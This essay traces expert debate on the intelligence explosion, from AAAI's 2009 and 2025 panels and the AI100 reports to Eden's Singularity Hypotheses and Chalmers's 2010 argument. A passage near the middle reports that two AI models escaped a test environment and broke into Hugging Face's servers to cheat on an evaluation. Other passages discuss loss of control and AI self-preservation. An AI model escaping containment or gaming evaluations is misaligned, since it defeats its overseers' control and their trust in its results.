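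The breakthrough in perception came from deep learning, as Arel had hoped, but Selman credited computing power and data more than neuroscience. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as evidence for Hans Moravec's hypothesis that hardware is the main limit on AI. Selman added that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks before it came.

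These reasons all concern how soon AI would become generally capable, not machines that design better machines. This suggests that the scepticism of 2009 had depended heavily on the slow pace of progress at the time. Selman was giving his own impression of the mood, not survey results. He also reported no agreement on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could contain or ban dangerous experiments, but face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous control. He thought it more promising for researchers to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them.

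Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, wrote that many of the questions from the AAAI study would be hard to address in a single setting. So he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which appoints a new panel every five years. His list of topics included whether a superintelligence could escape human control and what research would help people understand an intelligence explosion. He still thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably outweigh such concerns, but he now described the matter as open and wrote that studies might show the feared outcomes were infeasible or help make them less likely.

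The first AI100 panel was more dismissive than its founder. Five of its seventeen members had taken part in the 2009 study. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". This time the panel gave some reasons, noting that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own and that each application of AI took years of specialised research. Those facts supported a forecast for the near future, but not the much stronger claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

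### The 2025 panel and its survey

AAAI returned to the subject under another president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. She and 24 researchers she recruited worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, holding monthly calls and one full-day meeting. Seven members of the 2009 panel took part again, including both chairs. The report (AAAI 2025) came out in March 2025, with seventeen chapters on topics from hardware to geopolitics. One chapter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. Norvig, who had used GDP figures to challenge Kurzweil in 2007, contributed to it. Each chapter describes its topic's history and open problems, so readers can follow much more of the reasoning than they could in 2009.

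The chapter on ethics and safety helps explain the earlier panel's attitude. Its chairs, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, describe a field that had suffered several "winters" after promising too much. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role. Conitzer and Russell observe that recent advances have made some of the ideas once considered futuristic less so. They also give the argument for expecting a loss of control, which the 2009 report lacks. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a very capable system may pursue the wrong ones, and almost any objective gives it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

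Opinion had shifted on robots as well. Alan Mackworth, who served on the 2009 panel and the committee that oversaw the 2016 report, chaired the 2025 chapter on AI systems with physical bodies. The chapter reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building such systems with human-level performance or better.

Rossi's panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked or studied mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America. Two results on AGI drew attention:

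- 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.
- 77 per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly, as van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The first result is easy to overstate. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* applied it to all 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent chose AI with physical bodies, and about 55 per cent chose reasoning. If the share for AGI was somewhere between, the 76 per cent stands for roughly 110 to 200 people. Those who chose the topic may also have held stronger views on it than the rest, and Rossi's introduction does not say how many members received the survey and ignored it. This selection effect could push the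 figure in either direction. (Larger surveys of AI experts have used more careful sampling.)

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the question to language models, but respondents were judging current approaches in general. Someone can also doubt that scaling is enough and still expect an intelligence explosion, if AI systems help to invent the missing methods. The 76 per cent therefore does not measure belief in Good's mechanism or show whether the scepticism of 2009 had survived.

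The second result is a judgment about priorities. A researcher who believed AGI was very close might be especially keen to put risks and benefits first.

### How the answers look in late 2026

AI systems have improved very quickly since the survey. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measured how long a task, in human working time, the best systems could complete at least half the time. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reports that this length doubled eight times, from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours by April 2026. METR then said its methods could no longer measure the best systems accurately. The essay also describes AI as having gone from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems, but as still quite bad at long-form writing.

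Of those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which follow explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. This view fits badly with the progress of language models, which learn mainly from data and have become far better at mathematics than most of those respondents probably expected.

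Whether the 76 per cent were wrong depends partly on what counts as scaling. The third AI100 report, published in November 2026, credits scaling with the chief advances of the previous five years. According to the summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), it also finds that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power, and that developers now rely more on reasoning and on giving models more computing time for each answer. A sceptic could call these methods new and claim to have been right that scaling alone would not suffice. But models that reason before answering already existed when the survey appeared, so it is at least as natural to call them current approaches. On that reading, the majority's position looks much weaker than it did in March 2025.

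The best remaining evidence for the sceptics comes from AI's performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI systems handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. This is a reason to expect a slower route to AGI, but it does not show that current approaches will fail to reach it.

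Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, a member of the 2025 AAAI panel, chaired the new AI100 report. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of his November seminar, lists as one topic why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. Selman had said much the same about neural networks a decade earlier. AI researchers had therefore twice been too pessimistic about a method that many of them knew well, which is a reason to give their general impressions less weight when they offer no argument for them.

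The 2009 panel did better on nearer dangers. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case at the time. The 2026 AI100 report treats cybersecurity as a major area of risk. The evidence on loss of control is mixed. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, without being told to, escaped from a test environment that summer and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The panel had doubted only a large-scale loss of control, and this incident was far smaller.

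## Conference tracks and a book with printed rebuttals, 2009 to 2016

### Five questions

In July 2009, five months after AAAI's panel met at Asilomar, the computer scientist Amnon Eden organised a conference track called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" and invited researchers to submit papers. He ran it at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona that summer and again in Munich in October 2010. Eden (2016) recalled in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics had by then made many valid arguments, but that nobody could tell which claim they were attacking.

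The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, shared the call for papers with its readers. The call listed eight topics, including the evidence for acceleration, a critical look at past predictions, the nature of an intelligence explosion and ways to prevent unsafe AI. Foresight expected a track chaired by "a real computer scientist" to be "more meaty" than popular discussions.

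For Munich, Eden (2010) put five questions to the contributors:

1. What exactly does the singularity hypothesis claim?
2. Could evidence refute or support it, and how?
3. Is a singularity a sudden change, like water turning to steam, or a long process?
4. What evidence from the history of technology or from economics points to one by 2050?
5. What is accelerating, and by which measure?

The second and fifth questions are the hardest. Kurzweil could answer the fifth for computing, using speed per dollar, but he had no comparable measure for technology as a whole.

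Researchers from the Singularity Institute, Dartmouth College and elsewhere presented papers, discussed methods for estimating risk, and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. Eden reports that the organisers mainly concluded that the issues needed more clarification and had not yet been properly debated. He adds that no participant argued for ignoring AI risks. If so, the tracks may have lacked the opponents a debate needs. The organisers tried to include such opponents in a book.

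### How the book worked

Eden and three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, issued a call for essays on 15 October 2010, nine days after the Munich conference ended. Eden says they invited almost every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject. Springer published the book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a 2012 copyright date, though its page for the book dates the hardback to April 2013. In *About the Volume*, the editors say they wanted peer-reviewed essays that would turn the hypothesis into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

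The five questions had grown to fifteen. The additions included the conditions for an intelligence explosion and whether Moore's law is on a par with the laws of thermodynamics. In their overview, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, also condensed the advocates' case into what they called the Argument from Acceleration:

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
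2. There are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So such a transformation is likely.

This is Kurzweil's argument. Good's does not depend on a long history of acceleration. The difference matters for the book's critics because most of them attack the second or third premise.

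The overview also describes earlier forms of the argument. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams measured progress by the amount of coal that society burned, and he later fitted formulas to history that put the climax at about 2025. The editors note that this date is close to modern forecasts. Adams's example is also a warning about the fifth question, since hardly anyone today would measure progress in coal.

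The first three parts of the book cover machine superintelligence, its dangers, and enhanced humans, and the fourth presents sceptics' views. In a new feature, the editors asked known critics of each position to write a short rebuttal, which Springer printed directly after the essay. The table of contents lists 21 replies to 17 of the 19 essays, although Eden later wrote that every essay had one. The two essays without a reply are Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's, on how different an artificial mind might be from a human one, and David Roden's, on posthumans.

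Unlike Bostrom in *Futures*, the essayists were not given a chance to reply, so readers of the book can see an opponent's response to an essay but not whether its author had an answer.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Hanson's reply

The book's case for machine superintelligence opens with an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. While the essay was under peer review, Muehlhauser had asked readers of an online forum for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, by which they mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. If it arrives, they see a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. They also argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled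 one would benefit humanity enormously.

Unlike Kurzweil, they do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential or even that progress in AI will speed up. To estimate when AI might arrive, they begin with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that every year since the field's founding conference in 1956, someone has tossed a weighted coin to decide whether AI arrives that year. After 56 years without success, a 10 per cent chance per year looks very unlikely, because it would produce that many failures in a row only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent chance would do so more than half the time. The model therefore gives strong evidence against AI arriving next year but almost no indication of whether to expect it in two hundred years or two million.

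Muehlhauser and Salamon then list what could slow research down, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and what could speed it up. In chess, for example, IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at world-champion level in 1997. Six years later a program called Deep Junior did it with a hundredth of that, so most of the gain came from better algorithms. They conclude that it would be wrong to be 90 per cent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They call this claim reasonable but "not scientific", because technological forecasting is not advanced enough. The claim is far from the falsifiable conjecture the editors wanted.

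They base the second claim on the advantages of software. An artificial mind could use a warehouse full of hardware, while evolution limited the human brain to roughly 85 to 100 billion neurons. Its owners could copy it, along with its skills, as soon as they had the machines to run the copies. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to improve itself, since a more intelligent system is better at achieving goals.

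A footnote explains why progress might speed up abruptly, crediting the point to Hanson. Suppose machines do their share of AI design almost instantly and people do the rest at the old pace. Raising the machines' share from 50 to 51 per cent shortens each project only slightly, because people still do 49 per cent of the original work. Raising it from 98 to 99 per cent halves the time, because the human part falls from 2 per cent to 1. At 100 per cent, human work no longer limits the pace.

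This is a good argument that the last steps of automation matter most, but it assumes that each new design takes as much work as the one before. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention the exhaustion of easy discoveries only as an obstacle on the way to human-level AI, and they do not ask whether it would also slow the machines that come afterwards. They explicitly decline to discuss how fast the takeoff would be. The essay makes a reasonable case that machines could far surpass people, but gives much less support for an intelligence explosion.

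Hanson was well placed to press this point, having raised it with Yudkowsky in 1996. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, ranks him among the most informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which a single small team's system races ahead of the world. But his two-page reply addressed the third claim. He argued that the timing and likelihood of AI hardly matter, because Muehlhauser and Salamon's fears apply to any powerful descendants, and he illustrated this by quoting a passage from their essay with "descendants" in place of "machines". In his view, human power has grown at an increasing rate, and values change faster when power grows faster, so people increasingly live to see younger and stronger generations with values they dislike.

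Hanson then attacked Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy, which is for developers to work out how to give an AI stable, desirable goals before anyone builds a superhuman one. He called this "value totalitarianism", since it would sacrifice growth until someone was sure they could control the values of whoever came next. He also doubted that it was feasible. For it to work, designs with clearly specified goals would have to be among the first and most efficient kinds of AI, and either every team would have to adopt good values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He still accepted the approach as one of the options.

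The comparison with descendants is the weaker part. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered a similar argument that Hanson made against Chalmers, saying in a footnote that earlier conflicts between generations did not threaten the whole human species. Hanson's reply does not address this. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, an online post that reprints the reply, adds that people could call a computer virus or a bomb design their "child" without owing it what they owe their children. Hanson therefore needs to show that AI systems would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Human children inherit much of their parents' nature and culture, but nobody knows whether an AI would share our values by default.

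Hanson's objection about power is stronger. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest that a friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one. That would require the global control that worries him, and they do not explain who would exercise it or how anyone could correct a mistake.

### Modis and the S-curve

The most detailed attack on acceleration came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes business forecasts by fitting growth curves. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a synopsis for the book's blog, Modis (2011) gives what he considers the simplest objection, that every real process that grows exponentially is the early part of an S-curve. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows quickly while grass is plentiful, then more slowly as the grass runs out, and finally levels off.

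The usual equation for such a curve is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. If p is the share of the ceiling already reached, the matching exponential lies above the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 1 per cent when p is 1 per cent, 15 per cent when p is 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the midpoint. Modis thinks that most people would recognise a gap of 15 per cent. A process that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most about 13 per cent of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

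To refute Kurzweil, Modis also needs a limit on how much growth remains. Kurzweil says that computing and other technologies are approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis replies that a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of the full-grown tree's height. He places the knee at 7 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production, 8 per cent for world population and about 12 per cent for the number of transistors on a chip. If the knee falls in this range for the technologies Kurzweil describes, at most a 14-fold increase remains, which is too little for a singularity.

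Only the first step is sound. Modis himself points out that an exponential has no knee, and that the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Data that look exponential could have reached 10 per cent of the ceiling or a millionth of it. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, for example, had 1.2 million transistors, and personal computers were already changing office work. Anyone who had placed the knee there would have predicted a ceiling of about 17 million transistors, whereas Modis's own chart runs into the billions. He also constrained his transistor curve to level off in the late 2020s, so it isn't independent evidence of a ceiling.

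By Modis's account, Kurzweil answers the general argument by saying that growth will reach its distant ceilings only after the singularity, and that whenever one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis responds that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He is probably right that it eventually must, but the dispute is about when, which is hard to predict. His curve for American oil implied that annual output would keep falling, but output rose to record levels after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. The ceiling for computing depends on physics and engineering, and the early part of the curve does not reveal it.

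Some of Modis's other evidence is better. He fitted an S-curve and an exponential to the real GDP of the United States, and the S-curve fitted about three times as well by a standard measure of error. This supports Norvig's objection that the economy as a whole shows no sign of acceleration. Modis's greatest success was a forecast about AIDS. Using data only up to 1988, he predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3 per cent of American deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and the figures to 1995 matched his prediction. He concluded that societies restrain dangerous trends even without planning to. But people had years to respond to AIDS, and they might not have that long in an intelligence explosion.

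The same method failed with the Internet. Modis judged that rapid growth was over and put the ceilings at 72 per cent of the population in the United States, about 67 per cent in the European Union and, within ten years, 33 per cent in the rest of the world. About two thirds of all people were online by the early 2020s, so his ceiling for the rest of the world was far too low. He also tried to predict when Windows would end. Each version after Windows XP lasted little more than half as long as XP had, and from this he calculated that the technology was 69 to 80 per cent exhausted. But Microsoft chooses its release dates for business reasons, so the gaps between them are a poor measure of how much engineers can still improve.

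Vinge and Kurzweil each wrote a reply. The format suited the exchange with Kurzweil well, since Modis had aimed his essay at Kurzweil's book. The essay had less to do with Good's argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already allowed for S-curves, which are compatible with an intelligence explosion if the ceiling is far enough above the human level.

### A slowdown, and a cosmic view

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti go further than Modis. According to the editors' summary, they argue that singularity advocates have analysed the trends wrongly and that the pace of change is already slowing and even starting to decline. If they are right, the second premise of the Argument from Acceleration fails, and critics don't need to locate a ceiling. Yudkowsky wrote the printed reply. He was an apt choice because he defends Good's version and was agnostic about whether technology in general was accelerating.

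The slowdown thesis has held up poorly for AI, since deep learning began its rapid rise at about the time the book went to press. Even in 2012, a slowdown would have had more bearing on when human-level AI might arrive than on what it would do afterwards.

The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and measures it by energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. He argues that this has risen from galaxies and stars through plants and animals to human society and its machines, a range of systems that few other contributors try to measure. By a rough calculation, the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a human brain uses about 14, so the brain's value is some 70,000 times higher even though the Sun's total power is vastly greater. In an abstract on the book's blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Chaisson writes that brains, societies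 and technical devices now have comparable values and are the most complex systems on Earth.

He concludes that the coming singularity is "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, such as the emergence of life. He accepts the acceleration described in the overview but denies the discontinuity. He also directly answers the editors' question about what was accelerating and by which measure.

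But the measure is a doubtful guide to intelligence. An electric kettle uses around 2,000 watts per kilogram, more than a hundred times as much as a brain. A chip that did the same calculations with half the energy would be better engineered but score lower. Chaisson's conclusion also depends on the scale he chooses. The displacement of humankind by machines might be a minor event in the history of the universe and still be the most important one in human history. He doesn't deny that such machines could come, so his essay is more an argument about how to regard a singularity than a reason to doubt one.

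Modis, also a sceptic, wrote the reply to Chaisson. Apart from the reprinted AAAI report, the remaining sceptical essays treat belief in the singularity as a kind of faith.

### The reviews

Most of the available reviews are endorsements that the editors collected on the blog, largely from people with an interest in the subject. Some reviewers had closer ties to contributors. Marcus Hutter wrote that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic. Muehlhauser and Salamon thank him for comments, and their essay presents his theoretical work as a reason to expect AI this century. Harold Linstone, who called Modis's essay excellent, edited the journal on whose board Modis sat. The sociologist Ted Goertzel had written a paper with Ben Goertzel, a contributor.

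Ted Goertzel still made the most useful criticism. He thought many of the sceptics "demolish straw men" by attacking Kurzweil's popular books and ignoring the more careful essays in the same volume. This is a fair criticism of Modis, who hardly discusses Good's mechanism, but it is less fair given how the editors designed the book, since its overview presents Kurzweil's argument as the advocates' case. Goertzel found the sceptics most convincing about timing.

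David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, welcomed *Singularity Hypotheses* as a sign that a rigorous field of "singularity studies" was about to emerge. But he added that the field did not exist yet, and that the book's contributors often spoke "right past each other". Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon supports that second point. Springer's page for the book quotes Wood's praise without his criticism. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, also recommended the book, but said the arguments interested him less than the fact that so many serious people cared about them.

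An independent review of *Singularity Hypotheses* on the blog Bayesian Investor found the papers "of widely varying quality". The reviewer's favorite was the essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who argue that nothing is likely to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, though the reviewer expected slow experiments to be an important limit. Max More had made much the same objection to Vinge in 1998. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that nobody had asked whether the necessary kind of self-improvement might be provably impossible, in the way that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop.

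### Eden's verdict

In January 2016, Eden wrote a report for policymakers, published by the Sapience Project, a think tank. He sat on its board with Moor and David Pearce, two of his co-authors on the book's overview. He concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. In the 2012 overview, he and his co-authors had listed only acceleration and discontinuity and had taken superintelligence for granted.

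The definition usefully excludes ordinary technical progress, however fast. Its weak part is discontinuity, which Eden explains with Vinge's horizon, an idea both Bostrom and Kurzweil had rejected. He also allows the break to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, so almost any large change could qualify. The definition does not identify an observation that would count against the hypothesis.

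Eden then separates two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent on their own and one in which people do so by enhancing themselves with technology. He blames much of the confusion on writers who mix them up. The distinction matters because progress in machine learning is little evidence of whether surgeons could safely improve a brain. But he goes too far when he describes the first scenario as one of humanity's greatest threats and the second as its most magnificent achievement, since he warns elsewhere in the report that any superintelligence, including a posthuman one, might be as indifferent to ordinary people as people are to the animals they farm.

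His sharpest complaint is that critics keep arguing against the murderous robots of *Terminator*, while scholars who worry about AI fear machines that pursue badly chosen goals and are indifferent to people. The complaint is justified against some journalism, and his examples of critics attributing film plots to serious authors come from articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica. It does not apply to the sceptics in his own book, where Modis fitted curves and Chaisson compared flows of energy.

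J. Mark Bishop, a researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, refers to *Terminator* several times in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, but his sceptical case rests on three philosophical arguments. The first is that if running a program could make a robot conscious, then a cup of tea would be conscious too, because its changing physical states can be matched to the steps of the same program. The second, from the philosopher John Searle, is that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. The third, from the physicist Roger Penrose, is that mathematical insight is beyond any computation. Bishop infers that people working with AI will always outperform AI alone.

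These arguments deserve an answer, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had already given part of one. They argued that a chess program pursues its goal effectively without being conscious, so a dangerous machine need not be conscious either. The argument from mathematical insight does concern ability, but the rapid progress of AI systems in mathematics since then counts against it.

Eden is gentler with his own side. He writes that the history of science and technology suggests accelerating progress, but never mentions Modis or Plebe and Perconti, who had disputed this in the book he edited. He presents the statement that Ulam attributed to von Neumann as a forecast that the singularity would arrive, though Modis had pointed out that it refers only to the "appearance" of approaching one. Eden also asserts, without citing a survey, that experts largely agree about when human-level AI will come.

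His recollection that no participant in the tracks wanted AI risks ignored is weak evidence, because the selection effect from the Summits applies here too. It is also weak because a researcher can think an intelligence explosion very unlikely and still want someone to study the risks, as AAAI's panel did in 2009. By May 2013 the book's blog carried a call for essays for a second volume on the "upcoming technological singularity", a phrase that presupposes the singularity will happen.

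Eden states that he funded the research himself, which rules out pressure from a sponsor, such as a company that sells AI or a donor who fears it. But funding it himself did not make him a neutral judge of a debate he had organised and edited for seven years. The report also had a single author and, unlike the book, included no printed rebuttal.

He concedes that nobody has a clear definition of artificial intelligence, that the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence had not yet been tested in practice, and that a well-known argument for self-preserving AI holds only under particular assumptions. One of his three open questions is whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. He had asked his contributors a similar question in 2010, about what was accelerating and by which measure.

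## Chalmers's argument and its 26 commentaries, 2010 to 2012

In his 2010 article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, David Chalmers confined himself to Good's intelligence explosion and set it out as a chain of premises. Two years later, he answered 26 commentaries in the same journal. The contributors to Eden's book, by contrast, had to deal with several versions of the singularity hypothesis, and none of them could answer the critic whose rebuttal followed their essay.

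### Why academics had stayed away

Chalmers first thought about the subject in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory at Indiana University, and felt he had invented the idea himself. In 1996 he defended it on Australian television in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Doug Lenat. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to work the idea out properly.

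Chalmers thought that the idea should have interested philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that few had taken it up. The exceptions he named included Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec. Good was an eminent academic, yet his 1965 paper had little influence at the time, and the discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers called the resistance "a shame" and suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps caused it. This fits what Conitzer and Russell later wrote about AI researchers who had learned to avoid predictions. It fits philosophers less well, since they readily discuss speculative scenarios such as brains in vats.

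Chalmers hoped to bring "at least a modicum of rigour" to the subject, but he promised no knockdown arguments. If an advocate writes the case as premises and a conclusion, readers can see which premise an opponent has to deny and what else the opponent must then accept, though this doesn't make a doubtful premise more likely to be true.

### Three premises

Chalmers counts a system as human-level AI, or simply AI, if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and Chalmers adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to each line:

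1. People will create human-level AI before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion also means roughly "within centuries", with perhaps an extra century allowed. He chose such long periods to be conservative. He thought the main obstacle was software and distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The drawback of such long periods is that nothing that happens in the next few decades could refute the claim.

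Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be human-level AI. According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

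Chalmers deals quickly with several famous objections to AI, including those from Penrose and Searle that Bishop later used. Penrose holds that the brain uses non-computable processes, but he accepts that they are physical and involve quantum mechanics, so engineers might build a machine that uses them. Chalmers answers Searle by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour, because a system that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Bishop's arguments from Searle and from consciousness therefore do not affect Chalmers's conclusion, which is about behaviour.

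The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably were extendible, though he doubted that anyone would program a mind directly. Progress in machine learning has since supported his view of that method, as developers have kept improving their systems with more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

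The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, as when people ban the research or an AI+ sees no advantage in building a successor. Chalmers thought motivation was the more likely obstacle. When he raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

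Chalmers limits what counts as a "defeater", because if the term covered everything that could prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be almost trivially true. But he admits in a footnote that the boundary is blurry. Suppose each generation of machines needs ten times as much electricity as the one before, and the supply runs out at the fifth. The argument survives if the shortage counts as a defeater, but the amplification premise is false if the shortage means that the fifth machine never had the capacity to build a sixth. Chalmers says that how the shortage is classified does not matter for his purposes, but it matters a great deal to a critic who expects rising resource needs to be the main obstacle.

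### From better machines to an explosion

The amplification premise is a stricter version of Good's argument. Chalmers bases it on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people score 100 on some suitable scale, and the best machine they can build scores 110, making it 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine that this machine can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best that people could build, so it scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and so on. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, as Chalmers supposes for illustration, 49 generations are enough. The thesis therefore has to hold for only one kind of machine that people can build, and only over the generations needed.

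The calculation also depends on people being able to build something better than themselves. If the best machine they could build scored 95, the sequence would never begin, which Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. He thinks it more likely that evolution left people well short of any upper limit and that they can already improve on some of their own abilities.

Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. If a gain of 10 per cent led to gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines would never become more than about 21 per cent better than the people who started the process. He answers that a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a bigger gain in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, but who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing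 important.

The Turing example shows that a little extra talent can make a large difference to what someone designs. But the proportionality thesis requires the designs themselves to be better designers, and Turing's machines could not design machines at all. Hanson's 1998 observation is more relevant and counts against Chalmers, because engineers had used ever better computers to design chips without Moore's law speeding up.

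Chalmers then drops the assumption that intelligence is a single measurable thing. The argument can start instead from any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, as long as something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improves with it. This version is better because programming is easier to test than intelligence, and because it makes explicit that an explosion in programming would matter much less if other abilities did not follow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a more recent challenge on this point, rejects the assumption that minds form a single line from less to more intelligent, and warns against inferring broad ability from excellent results on one kind of task.

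### How the journal gathered its replies

Awret's *Introduction* (2012) describes how the symposium began. At a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Uziel Awret and Chalmers discussed Chalmers's lecture on the singularity and agreed that it would suit a special issue. Awret became the guest editor. The plan was to ask philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists, science-fiction writers and others for commentaries, and then have Chalmers respond. The invited and submitted papers filled two issues.

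The 26 papers had 28 authors, including nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the papers roughly by attitude to the singularity.

| Attitude | Papers | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse it as likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean towards it or discuss it sympathetically | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
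| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

These add up to 25. The remaining paper, by the philosopher Richard Brown, is about consciousness, and Chalmers put it in no group.

Fifteen of the 25 papers favour the singularity to some degree, whereas AAAI's panel had reported "overall skepticism" in 2009. But the symposium was not a survey, and it had a selection effect like that of the Summits. Its authors included Kurzweil, Bostrom and a researcher from the Singularity Institute. None of the nine philosophers wholly endorsed the claim. Three of the four full endorsements came from AI researchers and the other from the physicist Frank Tipler.

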